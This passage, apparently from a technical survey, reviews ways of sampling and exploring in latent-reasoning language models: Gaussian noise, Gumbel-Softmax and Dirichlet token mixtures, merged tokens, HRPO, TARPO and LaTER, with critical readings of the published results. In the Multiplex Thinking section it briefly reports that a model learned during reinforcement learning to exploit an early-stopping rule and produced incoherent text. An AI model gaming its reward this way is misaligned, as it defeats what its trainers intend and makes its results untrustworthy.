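Raising the noise share from 0 to 0.6 added 0.7 distinct answers per question but nearly halved coverage. The samples still varied at zero noise because dropout was on.

Coverage for a given number of attempts depends only on how often a sample is right. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^N$. Suppose one method is right 10% of the time and otherwise gives one of two wrong answers, while another is right 5% of the time and spreads its mistakes over ten wrong answers. With 16 attempts, the first method has an 81% chance of finding the solution and the second only 56%, even though its answers are far more varied.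 An arithmetic problem has one right answer and infinitely many wrong ones, so undirected variety mostly adds wrong answers.

Diversity among the thoughts is an even less direct measure. Cosine dissimilarity weights all 768 dimensions equally, while Coconut's thoughts vary mainly in a few of them. Noise can therefore make two thoughts much more dissimilar without changing anything that affects the answer.

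Some of the coverage also has little to do with reasoning. When the thoughts were entirely noise, at least one of five samples was still correct on 12.6% of the problems, so the model must have worked out or guessed those answers from the question alone. That rate is close to GPT-2's accuracy when it answers directly, so coverage can still include lucky guesses when the thoughts are randomised.

Noise weak enough to preserve good reasoning may also leave mistakes unchanged. Ouali and colleagues drew 16 samples for each question that the deterministic model got wrong. All 16 repeated its error on 34% of these questions for Coconut, 51% for CODI and 58% for PCCoT. Stronger noise would change more of these wrong answers but would also spoil more correct solutions. No single strength suits both kinds of question, which is the main argument for learning a strength that depends on the hidden state.

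### What a Gaussian cannot express

The learned sampler has been tested on two small models, using short arithmetic problems with a single numerical answer, and it helped the larger model less. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering is harder in 2,048 dimensions than in 768 and that deeper networks may correct disturbances before they take effect. If so, the method could help even less on models of practical size. It remains untested on proofs, programs or long chains of thoughts, where errors have more time to build up.

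The sampler also draws every coordinate independently, given the hidden state. If a useful change requires two coordinates to rise together, the sampler can vary both but can't correlate their changes. Coconut's thoughts appear to vary in a small number of directions, which may not align with individual coordinates. A Gaussian that included all the correlations would need 295,296 numbers to describe its spread at each step in GPT-2, compared with 768 for the independent version. Wang and colleagues decided against it because it would use more memory and could make training unstable.

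The density of the noise also helps little with scoring. The most likely value of Gaussian noise is its mean, so ranking trajectories by likelihood favours those that received the least noise. With fixed Gaussian noise, the deterministic chain would always rank highest. The likelihood of a written solution at least reflects how well each step follows from the previous ones.

Finally, a Gaussian has only one peak. A next-token distribution can give 0.5 to "subtract" and 0.3 to "add" without favouring anything in between. If the two operations correspond to separate regions of the hidden space, a Gaussian wide enough to reach both has its highest density somewhere between them, where the hidden states may not represent any sensible thought.

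## Drawing random mixtures of tokens

At each reasoning step, the model computes the next-token distribution. It then draws a random weight for every token and uses the weighted average of the token embeddings as its next input. This input is a soft token whose weights change from run to run. Unlike Gaussian noise, a random draw over the vocabulary can favour "subtract" and "add" without favouring anything between them. The method is a compromise between written reasoning, which keeps a single token, and Coconut, which skips the vocabulary.

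Building inputs from token embeddings also lets the method work on large models without training. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of input on an unmodified QwQ-32B, using the 30 problems of AIME 2024. When the model's raw hidden state was fed back in, it solved none of the problems and kept generating until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. It solved 6.66% with an equal average of the embeddings of the five most likely tokens, and 73.33% with soft tokens, which weight the embeddings by probability. An average of embeddings is therefore not always a usable input, and random weights have to stay close to the model's predictions.

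### Soft tokens without randomness

Researchers at Baidu compared plain soft tokens with ordinary decoding in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They used three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and eight benchmarks: four sets of competition mathematics, three sets of programming tasks, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 advanced science questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 72.13% with soft tokens, 71.57% with greedy decoding and 78.50% with ordinary token sampling. (The eight separate soft-token scores average 71.50%, so the printed figure is slightly too high.)

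One would expect a deterministic chain that mostly follows the top token to score close to greedy decoding. The match was looser for the other two models, with soft tokens scoring 2.6 points below greedy decoding on QwQ-32B and 2.4 points above it on Skywork-OR1-32B.

Zhang and colleagues had reported the opposite, with soft tokens beating ordinary sampling by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average across four mathematics and science benchmarks. Their rule for ending the reasoning early probably explains much of the disagreement. They tried 16 combinations of its two thresholds and reported the best. Using soft tokens, QwQ-32B solved 83.33% of AIME 2024 with the rule and 73.33% without it, compared with 76.88% for ordinary sampling.

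### The Gumbel-max trick

The usual way to randomise a soft token starts from an unusual way of sampling an ordinary one. Each token $i$ receives its own random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, which a program computes from a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

The program adds each token's noise $g_i$ to its log-probability $\log p_i$ and picks the token with the highest total. This method, called the Gumbel-max trick, picks token $j$ with probability exactly $p_j$.

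Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SofT-GRPO*, give a short proof. A Gumbel number falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If token $j$ has noise $g$, it beats token $i$ whenever $g_i$ is below $g + \log p_j - \log p_i$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-g}\, p_i/p_j)$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals, weighting by the density of $g$, which is $e^{-g}\exp(-e^{-g})$, and integrating gives

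$$P(j \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-g} \exp\left(-\frac{e^{-g}}{p_j}\right) dg = \int_0^\infty e^{-y/p_j}\, dy = p_j$$

The first step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, and the second substitutes $y = e^{-g}$.

So far this is only ordinary sampling by another route. Its advantage is that all the randomness now sits in the noise, and the final choice is a simple comparison that one can soften. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the comparison with a softmax:

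$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau_g\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau_g\big)}$$

The formula was designed as a smooth substitute for discrete choices, so that networks containing them could be trained by ordinary gradient descent. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced the same formula independently under another name. In latent reasoning, the weights $w_i$ replace the probabilities in the soft token.

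Suppose a model gives "subtract" a probability of 0.6, "add" 0.3 and "divide" 0.1, and the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.411, −0.004 and −2.603, so ordinary sampling with this noise would pick "add". The Gumbel temperature $\tau_g$ controls how much of the other two tokens remains in the mixture.

| Gumbel temperature | "subtract" | "add" | "divide" |
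|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.131 |

As $\tau_g$ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary token sampling, and as $\tau_g$ grows, the weights become equal. Changing $\tau_g$ never changes which token has the largest weight in a given draw, so "add" has the largest weight in 30% of draws at any setting. The model's own temperature, which acts on the probabilities before the noise is added, controls how often an unlikely token has the largest weight.

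The rest of the ranking also follows the model's probabilities. It has the same distribution as drawing tokens one at a time without replacement, so the probability that "add" comes first and "subtract" second is 0.3 × 0.6/0.7, or about 26%. The Baidu researchers call Gumbel-Softmax theoretically optimal for this reason, citing Luce's choice axiom, a principle about how choice probabilities should reflect the options' relative values. *LEPO* (2026) also favours Gumbel noise because it preserves the model's distribution more faithfully than other noise. These are good reasons to expect plausible mixtures, but they do not prove that a model reasons better with a mixture than with one token.

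### Dirichlet sampling

The Baidu researchers also tried the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that sum to 1. With a scale $\gamma$, the density of a set of weights is

$$f(w) \propto \prod_i w_i^{\gamma p_i - 1}$$

Each weight has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/(\gamma+1)$. When $\gamma$ is very small, nearly all the weight falls on one token, as in ordinary sampling. When $\gamma$ is very large, the weights are close to the original probabilities on every draw, so the mixture is nearly the plain soft token.

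One parameter therefore has to control both randomness and softness, the degree to which several tokens share the weight. For any random weights that average $p_i$,

$$\text{Var}(w_i) + \mathbb{E}[w_i(1-w_i)] = p_i(1-p_i)$$

The first term measures randomness, and the second measures softness, since it is zero when a weight is always 0 or 1. Their sum is fixed, so increasing one reduces the other. With $\gamma = 4$, randomness is a fifth of the total and softness is four fifths. This limit does not apply to Gumbel mixtures, because their average weights differ from the model's probabilities and become more equal as the temperature rises.

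Dirichlet sampling also changes how often each token has the largest weight in the mixture. Suppose "subtract" has a probability of 0.75 and "add" 0.25. Ordinary sampling and Gumbel-Softmax give "add" the largest weight in 25% of draws, but Dirichlet sampling does so in only 12.5% with $\gamma = 4$ and about 6% with $\gamma = 8$. If a model mostly follows the token with the largest weight, a large $\gamma$ brings back greedy behaviour.

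The Baidu researchers measured the trade-off on real predictions, using entropy for softness and divergence from the original distribution for randomness. With Dirichlet sampling, more softness meant less randomness, whereas with Gumbel-Softmax the divergence stayed high as the temperature changed the softness. However, this measure somewhat overstates the randomness of Gumbel-Softmax, because at high temperatures its nearly equal weights can be far from the original distribution even though they hardly vary between draws.

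### Results on three large models

The Baidu researchers tested ten values of $\gamma$ and seven Gumbel temperatures, and chose $\gamma = 4$ and a Gumbel temperature of 0.5. They kept ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 throughout. The table shows average scores over the eight benchmarks, in per cent. The last column recalculates the Gumbel average from the eight separate scores, because two of the printed averages don't match them.

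| Model | Plain soft tokens | Token sampling | Dirichlet | Gumbel, as printed | Gumbel, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.13 | 78.50 | 78.36 | 79.55 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.06 | 82.35 | 81.39 | 83.04 | 83.63 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 79.21 | 82.99 | 83.12 | 83.41 | 84.62 |

Most of the improvement over plain soft tokens comes from randomness, because ordinary sampling achieves it without mixing tokens. On the recalculated figures, switching from plain soft tokens to ordinary sampling gives 87% of the total gain with the DeepSeek model, 64% with QwQ and 70% with Skywork. Ordinary sampling is the zero-temperature limit of Gumbel-Softmax, so the remaining gain of 1.0 to 1.6 points is a fair estimate of what mixing adds.

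GPQA-Diamond accounts for a large part of that difference. Gumbel mixtures gained about five points there with both QwQ and Skywork, which is ten questions out of 198 and half of QwQ's total gain. The scores appear to come from single runs, and chance alone can give a single run on this test a standard error of up to 3.4 points. The baseline score for the DeepSeek model may also be low by chance. The Baidu researchers measured 60.60% for ordinary sampling, while Zhang and colleagues measured 63.10% with the same decoding settings and 16 samples per question. The Gumbel score was 63.13%, almost the same as the higher baseline.

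The AIME and AMC competition results are more reliable because they average 32 runs. Across these three tests, the mean gain over ordinary sampling was 0.3 points for DeepSeek, 1.1 for QwQ and 1.3 for Skywork. Softness may therefore help these models a little, but some of the gain could come from choosing the best of seven temperatures.

### Smaller models and repeated attempts

Two other groups tested the same method on smaller models without training them for it, and neither found the same gain in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues ran three models 32 times each on five mathematics benchmarks, using the Gumbel temperature of 0.5 that the Baidu researchers recommended. *DLaR* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two more models on four benchmarks and measured coverage with eight samples. All figures are averages in per cent.

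| Model | Accuracy, token sampling | Accuracy, Gumbel | Coverage, token sampling | Coverage, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (Zheng) | 58.09 | 56.28 | 83.23 | 82.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Zheng) | 25.79 | 24.96 | 56.26 | 55.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Zheng) | 73.62 | 73.44 | 88.07 | 89.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Luo) | 19.4 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (Luo) | 32.0 | 28.9 | 58.0 | 59.0 |

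Accuracy on a single attempt was slightly lower with mixtures in all five cases, and coverage rose slightly in three. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, most of the rise came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. Gumbel mixtures solved three more of them than token sampling did with each model. Without that benchmark, Llama's coverage would be 50.1% with Gumbel mixtures and 49.4% with token sampling, and Qwen's would be 62.9% and 64.0%. Dirichlet sampling looked much better on Qwen, with 63.5% coverage, but its whole advantage over token sampling also came from AMC 2023.

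The small differences make sense if models mostly follow the leading token. A mixture of two tokens tends to be most even when both are equally likely. Even then, at a Gumbel temperature of 0.5, the leading token gets more than 0.7 of the weight in about 79% of draws. QwQ-32B treated mixtures that lopsided almost exactly like the leading token alone, so random mixtures amount to ordinary sampling with a little weight left on the other tokens.

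Luo and colleagues blame the fixed settings, arguing that the same noise level at every step is too high for some steps and too low for others. They raise the Gumbel temperature where the model is less certain, and *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) also varies it from step to step. But a higher Gumbel temperature gives the other tokens more weight in the mixture without making an unlikely token more likely to have the largest weight. The random choice of which token has the largest weight already adapts to uncertainty, because it follows the model's probabilities.

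### What the mixtures restore and what they cost

Random mixtures restore the first three uses of the next-token distribution almost fully. Repeated runs produce different trajectories, the model's temperature controls how widely they spread, and top-k or nucleus filtering removes implausible tokens before the draw. This is a clear advantage over adding noise to hidden states, which requires retuning for each model. The chain can also vary in length, because it ends when the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the top token.

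Sampling mixtures from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution only partly restores the ability to score them. The distribution has a closed-form density, so the policy ratio used in reinforcement learning can be computed again. But the density is over the token weights, not over the averaged embedding that the model receives. Many different sets of weights can produce the same average, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions. The density also depends on the Gumbel temperature, so it cannot be interpreted like the probability of a written solution.

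The drawback is that every thought has to be an average of token embeddings, a restriction that Coconut's thoughts don't have. Each embedding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has 1,536 numbers, but a mixture of 30 tokens can vary in at most 29 directions at any one step. Even among the possible mixtures, Zheng and colleagues suggest that very evenly spread ones are hard for a model to interpret and may make its reasoning degrade or repeat itself.

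The chains are also about as long as written ones. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the untrained 1.5B model averages 10,482 tokens per problem with Gumbel mixtures and 10,033 with ordinary tokens. Coconut and CODI, by contrast, replace a short written solution with six vectors. Random mixtures restore sampling but lose the main practical benefit of latent reasoning, and the model still has to score the entire vocabulary at every step.

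### Reasoning without the output head

Koriagin and colleagues remove the full vocabulary from the reasoning steps while keeping a distribution to sample from. The output head (the decoding matrix) scores about 150,000 tokens at every step in the Qwen models. Their method, Soft Latent Thinking, replaces it during reasoning with a smaller network called a projector:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{enc}} h_t), \qquad w = \text{Gumbel-Softmax}(p), \qquad s_t = W_{\text{dec}}^\top w$$

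The first matrix scores $K$ learned vectors, and the second averages those vectors with the random weights to form the next input, $s_t$. $K$ is 12,288 for the 1.5B model and 24,576 for Llama 3.2 3B. The model switches back to its ordinary head to write the answer. Despite the paper's title, the model still has a softmax over a finite list, although the list no longer has to consist of tokens, so sampling works exactly as before.

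The vectors start as copies of the embeddings of the most frequent tokens in mathematical text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them together with small additions to the main network. This means thoughts could in principle be something other than averages of token embeddings, but the vectors changed very little. Restoring the original copies in the trained 1.5B model lowered its coverage on AIME 2024 from 80.0% to 76.7%, a difference of one problem.

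Compared with Zheng and colleagues' trained version of full-vocabulary mixtures, the projector gave lower accuracy and higher coverage:

| Model | Accuracy, full vocabulary | Accuracy, projector | Coverage at 32, full vocabulary | Coverage at 32, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.39% | 57.32% | 85.18% | 86.22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.83% | 26.58% | 57.06% | 60.70% |

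Koriagin and colleagues argue that the smaller list makes individual attempts less precise but more varied. The loss of accuracy is clear, but the evidence for better coverage is weaker. Nearly all of Llama's 3.6-point gain comes from about three extra problems on AIME 2024 and three on AMC 2023. When the researchers switched the trained 1.5B model back to the full vocabulary without changing its other weights, coverage on AIME 2024 stayed at 80.0%, so training the main network may matter more than shortening the list. In a single trial on the larger Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 76.4% to 68.4% and coverage stayed at 93.3%, though the model used less than half as many tokens.

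Removing the head speeds up generation by only about 5%. The scoring step takes about a fifth as much compute, but the rest of the network still has to run. Removing the head also takes the end-of-reasoning marker off the list of possible steps, so the model instead stops when its latest vector points in nearly the same direction as that marker's embedding.

The shorter list is also specific to the subject the projector was trained on. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the projector trained on mathematics cut the 1.5B model's accuracy from 68.1% to 54.0% and its coverage with 32 samples from 93.9% to 87.2%. Koriagin and colleagues attribute the drop to Python keywords, identifiers and indentation missing from the list. With the projector switched off and the full vocabulary restored, accuracy rose to 70.0%.

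## Keeping discrete draws inside a continuous chain

A Gumbel-Softmax mixture gives every token a random weight, and the mixture's density is harder to use than a token's probability. A model can avoid using that density by drawing ordinary tokens from the next-token distribution and using them to build its next input. Temperature, nucleus sampling and the policy ratio then work almost as they do in written reasoning. Some methods merge several drawn tokens into one vector, others add a vector to a single token, and others switch between tokens and vectors.

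### Merging several tokens into one input

Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, draw $K$ tokens at each reasoning step. The draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so the model still runs only once per step. In the simplest version, the next input is the average of the drawn tokens' embeddings:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e(k_{t,j}), \qquad k_{t,j} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, c_{<t})$$

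The model switches to writing its answer when the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the most probable token. Tang and colleagues rejected the rule of ending the reasoning after several confident steps because the model learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning and produced incoherent text.

Because the draws are independent, the probability of a step is a product of $K$ ordinary token probabilities. The log-likelihood of the whole chain is therefore a double sum:

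$$\log \pi(c \mid x) = \sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p(k_{t,j} \mid x, c_{<t})$$

Suppose the model gives "subtract" a probability of 0.5, "add" 0.3, "divide" 0.15 and "yesterday" 0.05. With $K = 3$, drawing "subtract", "subtract" and "add" in that order has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. The next input is two thirds "subtract" and one third "add". Three orders give this mixture, so its total probability is 0.225. The formula leaves out the factor of 3, but this doesn't affect training because the factor is the same before and after an update and cancels in the policy ratio.

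The amount of mixing depends on how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.99, all three draws select it 97% of the time, in which case the input is that token's ordinary embedding. If four tokens are equally likely, all three draws match only 6% of the time and are all different 38% of the time.

Gozeten and colleagues use the same procedure in CoT2, where they call it multi-token sampling and treat $K$ as a fixed budget. With $K = 1$, it is ordinary written reasoning. As $K$ grows, each token's share of the draws approaches its probability, so the input approaches the plain soft token and the chain becomes deterministic. The variance of a token's weight is

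$$\text{Var}(w_i) = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}$$

so $K = 3$ keeps a third of the variance of ordinary sampling. A Dirichlet draw with scale $K - 1$ has the same variance, which means that multi-token sampling also trades randomness for softness.

Tang and colleagues argue that exploration grows with $K$ because $K$ independent draws have $K$ times the entropy of one. This entropy counts the order of the draws, which averaging discards. For two equally likely tokens, three ordered draws have an entropy of 2.08, while their average has an entropy of only 1.26. When $K$ is very large, the draws have very high entropy but produce almost identical inputs.

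Averaging also favours the more likely token. If "subtract" has a probability of 0.75 and "add" 0.25, "add" has the larger weight in only 16% of averages of three draws. By default, Tang and colleagues also weight the drawn tokens by their probabilities. "Add" then has the larger weight only when all three draws are "add", which happens 1.6% of the time. For a model that follows only the token with the larger weight, the unweighted and weighted averages would be equivalent to ordinary sampling at temperatures of about 0.65 and 0.27.

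### Results for merged tokens

Tang and colleagues tested two distilled DeepSeek models with $K = 3$. They trained each with GRPO for 300 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, once with ordinary tokens and once with merged ones. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, averaged from the separate scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling, no training | 29.8% | 35.8% |
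| Gumbel mixtures, no training | 31.0% | 40.3% |
| Merged tokens, no training | not reported | 40.5% |
| Token sampling, GRPO | 30.5% | 37.7% |
| Merged tokens, GRPO | 31.4% | 41.6% |

Merging tokens raised the 7B model's average score by 4.7 points before any training. GRPO then added 1.1 points with merged tokens, compared with 2.0 points for ordinary tokens. These averages therefore provide no evidence that merging makes reinforcement learning more effective.

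Part of the initial gain probably comes from the length limit. Tang and colleagues capped every response at 4,096 tokens, but the 1.5B model averages about 10,000 tokens per problem on hard mathematics without a tight limit, so many attempts must have been cut off before reaching an answer. Raising the limit to 5,120 tokens lifted the untrained 7B model from 35.8% to 39.6% with ordinary sampling, close to the 40.5% it reached with merged tokens under the lower limit. During training, the merged chains were also shorter than the ordinary ones, so more of them could finish within the limit. Zheng and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from Gumbel mixtures on the same 7B model, in tests where it averaged over 73%.

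The coverage results are more favourable to merging. The trained 7B model solved about 55% of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 1,024 attempts with merged tokens and about 40% with ordinary ones, a difference of four or five problems. The gap widened with more attempts on the harder benchmarks and mostly disappeared on MATH-500, where both versions solved nearly everything. If merging only acted like a lower temperature, its coverage should fall behind at large sample sizes, so it apparently does something more. The length limit may affect these figures too.

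Most of the benefit came from the second token. On AMC 2023, accuracy rose from 44.7% with one token to 49.6% with two and 50.7% with three, and six tokens made little further difference. Policy entropy fell during training by 9.4% with $K = 1$, 5.8% with $K = 2$, 6.0% with $K = 3$ and 7.1% with $K = 6$. Merging therefore slowed the loss of exploration, but raising $K$ above 2 did not slow it further.

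The model often merges alternatives that differ only trivially. Tang and colleagues print a full chain for a problem about six cars choosing between three lanes. Many of its mixtures combine different wordings, such as "the" with "these" or "So" with "Thus", and relatively few combine different ways of solving the problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had found much the same in QwQ-32B's soft tokens.

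### Training CoT2 with multi-token sampling

The product of $K$ probabilities makes the policy ratio more volatile. If an update makes each of three drawn tokens 10% more likely, the ratio for the step is 1.1³, or 1.33, which is already beyond the usual clipping limit of 1.2. Gozeten and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean:

$$\rho_t = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(k_{t,j})}{p_{\text{old}}(k_{t,j})}\right)^{1/K}$$

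In the example this gives 1.1, which is on the same scale as the ratio for a single answer token. Like the averaged log-density in *GTS*, it is more stable but no longer the true likelihood ratio.

The tests used very small models trained from scratch. On the puzzle of choosing plus and minus signs, a one-layer model with 32 dimensions scored 43.5% after learning to write its steps. GRPO raised this to 51.6% with $K = 1$, 55.7% with $K = 3$ and 50.4% with $K = 6$. Ordinary reinforcement learning ($K = 1$) thus accounts for two thirds of the best gain, and merging too many tokens removed the advantage.

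On the graph puzzles, the models that had learned written steps gained most. With $K = 12$, their accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.0% on ProntoQA and from 68.5% to 72.8% on ProsQA. Models that had already learned to follow several paths at once gained 2.3 points on ProntoQA and 0.8 on ProsQA. Gozeten and colleagues report no results with $K = 1$ on these puzzles, so we can't separate the effect of merging from that of reinforcement learning.

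Training also made the mixtures narrower. On the sign puzzle with 24 dimensions and $K = 6$, the entropy of the first step fell from 0.45 to 0.12. The model apparently learned from the reward to commit early, even though the method allowed it to keep several options open.

### Adding a vector to a sampled token

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, keep a single draw and supplement it. Their method, HRPO, samples a token in the usual way and looks up its embedding $r$. It also computes a soft token $s$ from the same distribution, rescaled to keep its size suitable as an input. A learned gate blends the two:

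$$b_t = \alpha_t \odot r_t + \beta_t \odot s_t \odot \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}$$

Here $b_t$ is the blended input, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each coordinate. Small trained layers compute both lists from the sampled token's embedding. Training starts with $\alpha_t$ close to 1, so the model at first receives almost ordinary tokens. The square-root factor on the soft token is 0.14 when $\alpha_t = 0.99$ and 0.31 when $\alpha_t = 0.95$. This factor rose steadily during training.

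The soft token brings in information from the hidden state that the sampled token leaves out. Yue and colleagues also tried feeding back only the raw hidden state, but the model produced nonsense and never received a reward. Training with plain soft tokens did about as well as HRPO for the first few hundred steps, but then rewards collapsed and recovered only slowly.

Given the question and the sampled tokens, the blended inputs contain no further randomness. The likelihood of a chain is therefore a product of one token probability per step, each conditioned on the earlier blended inputs:

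$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, b_{<t})$$

A weight update changes the vectors as well as the probabilities, so an old chain no longer contains the inputs the new model would have received. Yue and colleagues therefore use each group of attempts for one update, then discard it. They drop the policy ratio and multiply log-probabilities by advantages.

The HRPO experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and greedy decoding at evaluation, so they include no coverage results. On five mathematics and science benchmarks, models trained with HRPO averaged 61.7% at the smaller size and 70.0% at the larger, compared with 60.7% and 69.1% for GRPO. HRPO's averages combine results from different settings for different benchmarks. With any single soft-token temperature, its average is between 60.5% and 61.6% for the smaller model and between 69.0% and 69.4% for the larger.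 Its lead over GRPO is then at most 0.9 and 0.3 points, respectively, and at the highest temperature it falls slightly behind.

The gain was clearer on questions that the model answered using retrieved Wikipedia passages, where the smaller model averaged 33.7% with HRPO, 26.1% with GRPO and 30.7% with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. HRPO also beat hidden-state reasoning on the same 1.5B model, scoring 72.0% on GSM8K against 65.8% for CODI and 31.5% for Coconut. But HRPO writes out a token at every step, while CODI and Coconut compress their reasoning into a few vectors.

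### Choosing between a token and a vector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TARPO*, make the choice of format itself random. A small linear layer, the router, reads the hidden state and gives a probability $\rho$ to each of two options. With the "hard" option, the model samples a token and feeds back its embedding. With the "soft" option, it feeds back a weighted average of the 30 most likely tokens. The probability of a step is

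$$P(\text{step}) = \begin{cases} \rho(\text{hard} \mid h_t)\; p(v \mid x, u_{<t}) & \text{if the model samples token } v \\ \rho(\text{soft} \mid h_t) & \text{if it uses the average} \end{cases}$$

where $u_{<t}$ stands for the earlier inputs. If the router gives "hard" a probability of 0.9 and "subtract" has a probability of 0.5, the model takes the token "subtract" with probability 0.45 and the average with probability 0.1. These probabilities cover every possible step and add up to 1. GRPO-style advantages then train the router at every step and the token probabilities at the hard steps. The initial settings give the hard option a probability of about 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the model.

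Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and drew 32 attempts per question on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, HRPO | Accuracy, TARPO | Coverage at 32, GRPO | Coverage at 32, HRPO | Coverage at 32, TARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 41.73% | 42.16% | 42.36% | 77.39% | 76.51% | 78.31% |
| 3B | 53.10% | 53.20% | 53.61% | 81.65% | 81.55% | 82.80% |
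| 7B | 62.49% | 62.42% | 62.92% | 82.90% | 82.28% | 84.50% |

The improvements are small, and the short AMC 2023 test accounts for much of the extra coverage. On the 7B model, TARPO covered three more AMC problems than GRPO. Without that benchmark, its lead in coverage would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.1 on the 7B model, and to 0.5 and 0.8 on the other two. HRPO's coverage was slightly below GRPO's at every size, so its soft tokens did not widen exploration.

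Zhang and colleagues also made the 3B model trained with GRPO use plain soft tokens for all its reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed at 53.2%, but coverage with 32 attempts fell from 81.7% to 54.1%. Without the draws, the 31 further attempts solved almost no new problems, even though the model could still sample its written answer.

TARPO also produced shorter chains than other trained models. After TARPO training on mathematics, the 3B model averaged 338 steps on science and programming questions, counting both tokens and vectors, compared with 412 tokens for GRPO. It also had higher accuracy than GRPO (55.4% against 53.9%) and higher coverage (92.7% against 91.2%). The untrained model used only 263 tokens and had the highest coverage, 93.8%.

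### Vectors first, written reasoning afterwards

In *LaTER*, the model first reasons in a short chain of vectors, then writes out the rest of its reasoning as text while attending to what it computed in the latent phase. The untrained version turns each hidden state into a usable input by multiplying it by a fixed matrix calculated from the model's output and input embeddings. It uses the probe's entropy and top token to decide when to switch to text.

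Only the written tokens $y$ are random, so the likelihood is that of ordinary text with the $S$ latent steps added to the prompt:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, h_{1:S}, y_{<t})$$

Every attempt at a question therefore starts from the same vectors. A system could compute them once and reuse them for all its samples, but a mistake in the latent phase would carry over to every sample.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-14B to reason this way, using about 70,000 examples. For each problem, a stronger model wrote a brief idea of the solution and a shortened derivation. The number of latent steps was half the number of tokens in the brief idea, or 41 on average. A small network replaced the fixed matrix, and an additional loss trained the model when to leave the latent phase. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same data without latent steps.

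| Version of Qwen3-14B | Average over seven benchmarks | AIME 2025 | Tokens per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no extra training | 84.0% | 70.0% | 15,730 |
| LaTER, no extra training | 84.5% | 73.3% | 10,661 |
| Written reasoning, trained | 83.7% | 73.3% | 12,687 |
| LaTER, trained | 86.6% | 80.0% | 10,575 |

The trained version was more accurate than its written counterpart on all seven benchmarks, though the gap on AIME was only two problems. It used 20% to 38% fewer tokens than the original model.

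The untrained version was less reliable. On GPQA, it used 29% fewer tokens with Qwen3-14B but lost two points of accuracy. With OLMo3-32B-Think, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.6% to 93.6%. With a distilled Llama model, it used 37% fewer tokens on AIME but 17% more on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Li and colleagues describe the latent phase as exploration, but they report no coverage, so it is unknown whether the shared latent phase makes the written attempts more alike.

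### Randomness that enters only through tokens

These methods arguably sidestep the problem of exploring in a continuous space, because the drawn tokens and any routing choices determine every vector in the chain. If two HRPO attempts sample the same words, they also contain the same vectors, so a reward cannot show that a different vector would have worked better at that point. Merging tokens does produce inputs that written reasoning cannot, but these are only averages of a few embeddings.

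The method in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* illustrates the objection well because its latent steps are actual hidden states. The model, Qwen3-8B, writes one special token to open a latent block and another to close it. GRPO applies to these two tokens and the ordinary text, but the latent steps contribute no term to the likelihood. To save memory, training also doesn't track gradients through the latent steps. The paper acknowledges that these steps were shaped mainly by the earlier supervised curriculum.

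Reinforcement learning raised this model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.7% to 79.3%. During training, the share of problems on which it used a latent block fell from 81% to 58%, even though the reward included a bonus for correct answers that used one. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on written solutions scored slightly higher, at 80.6%, and used about 2,080 tokens per problem, compared with 1,720 visible tokens for the latent version.

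The objection matters little for many purposes. The algorithms that Xu and Sato use to separate written from latent reasoning require a source of randomness, and tokens drawn during the chain can supply it. The coverage results for TARPO and merged tokens show that a chain can include vectors without losing the variety of written reasoning. These methods also keep directly computable likelihoods, which adding noise to a deterministic chain does not by itself provide.

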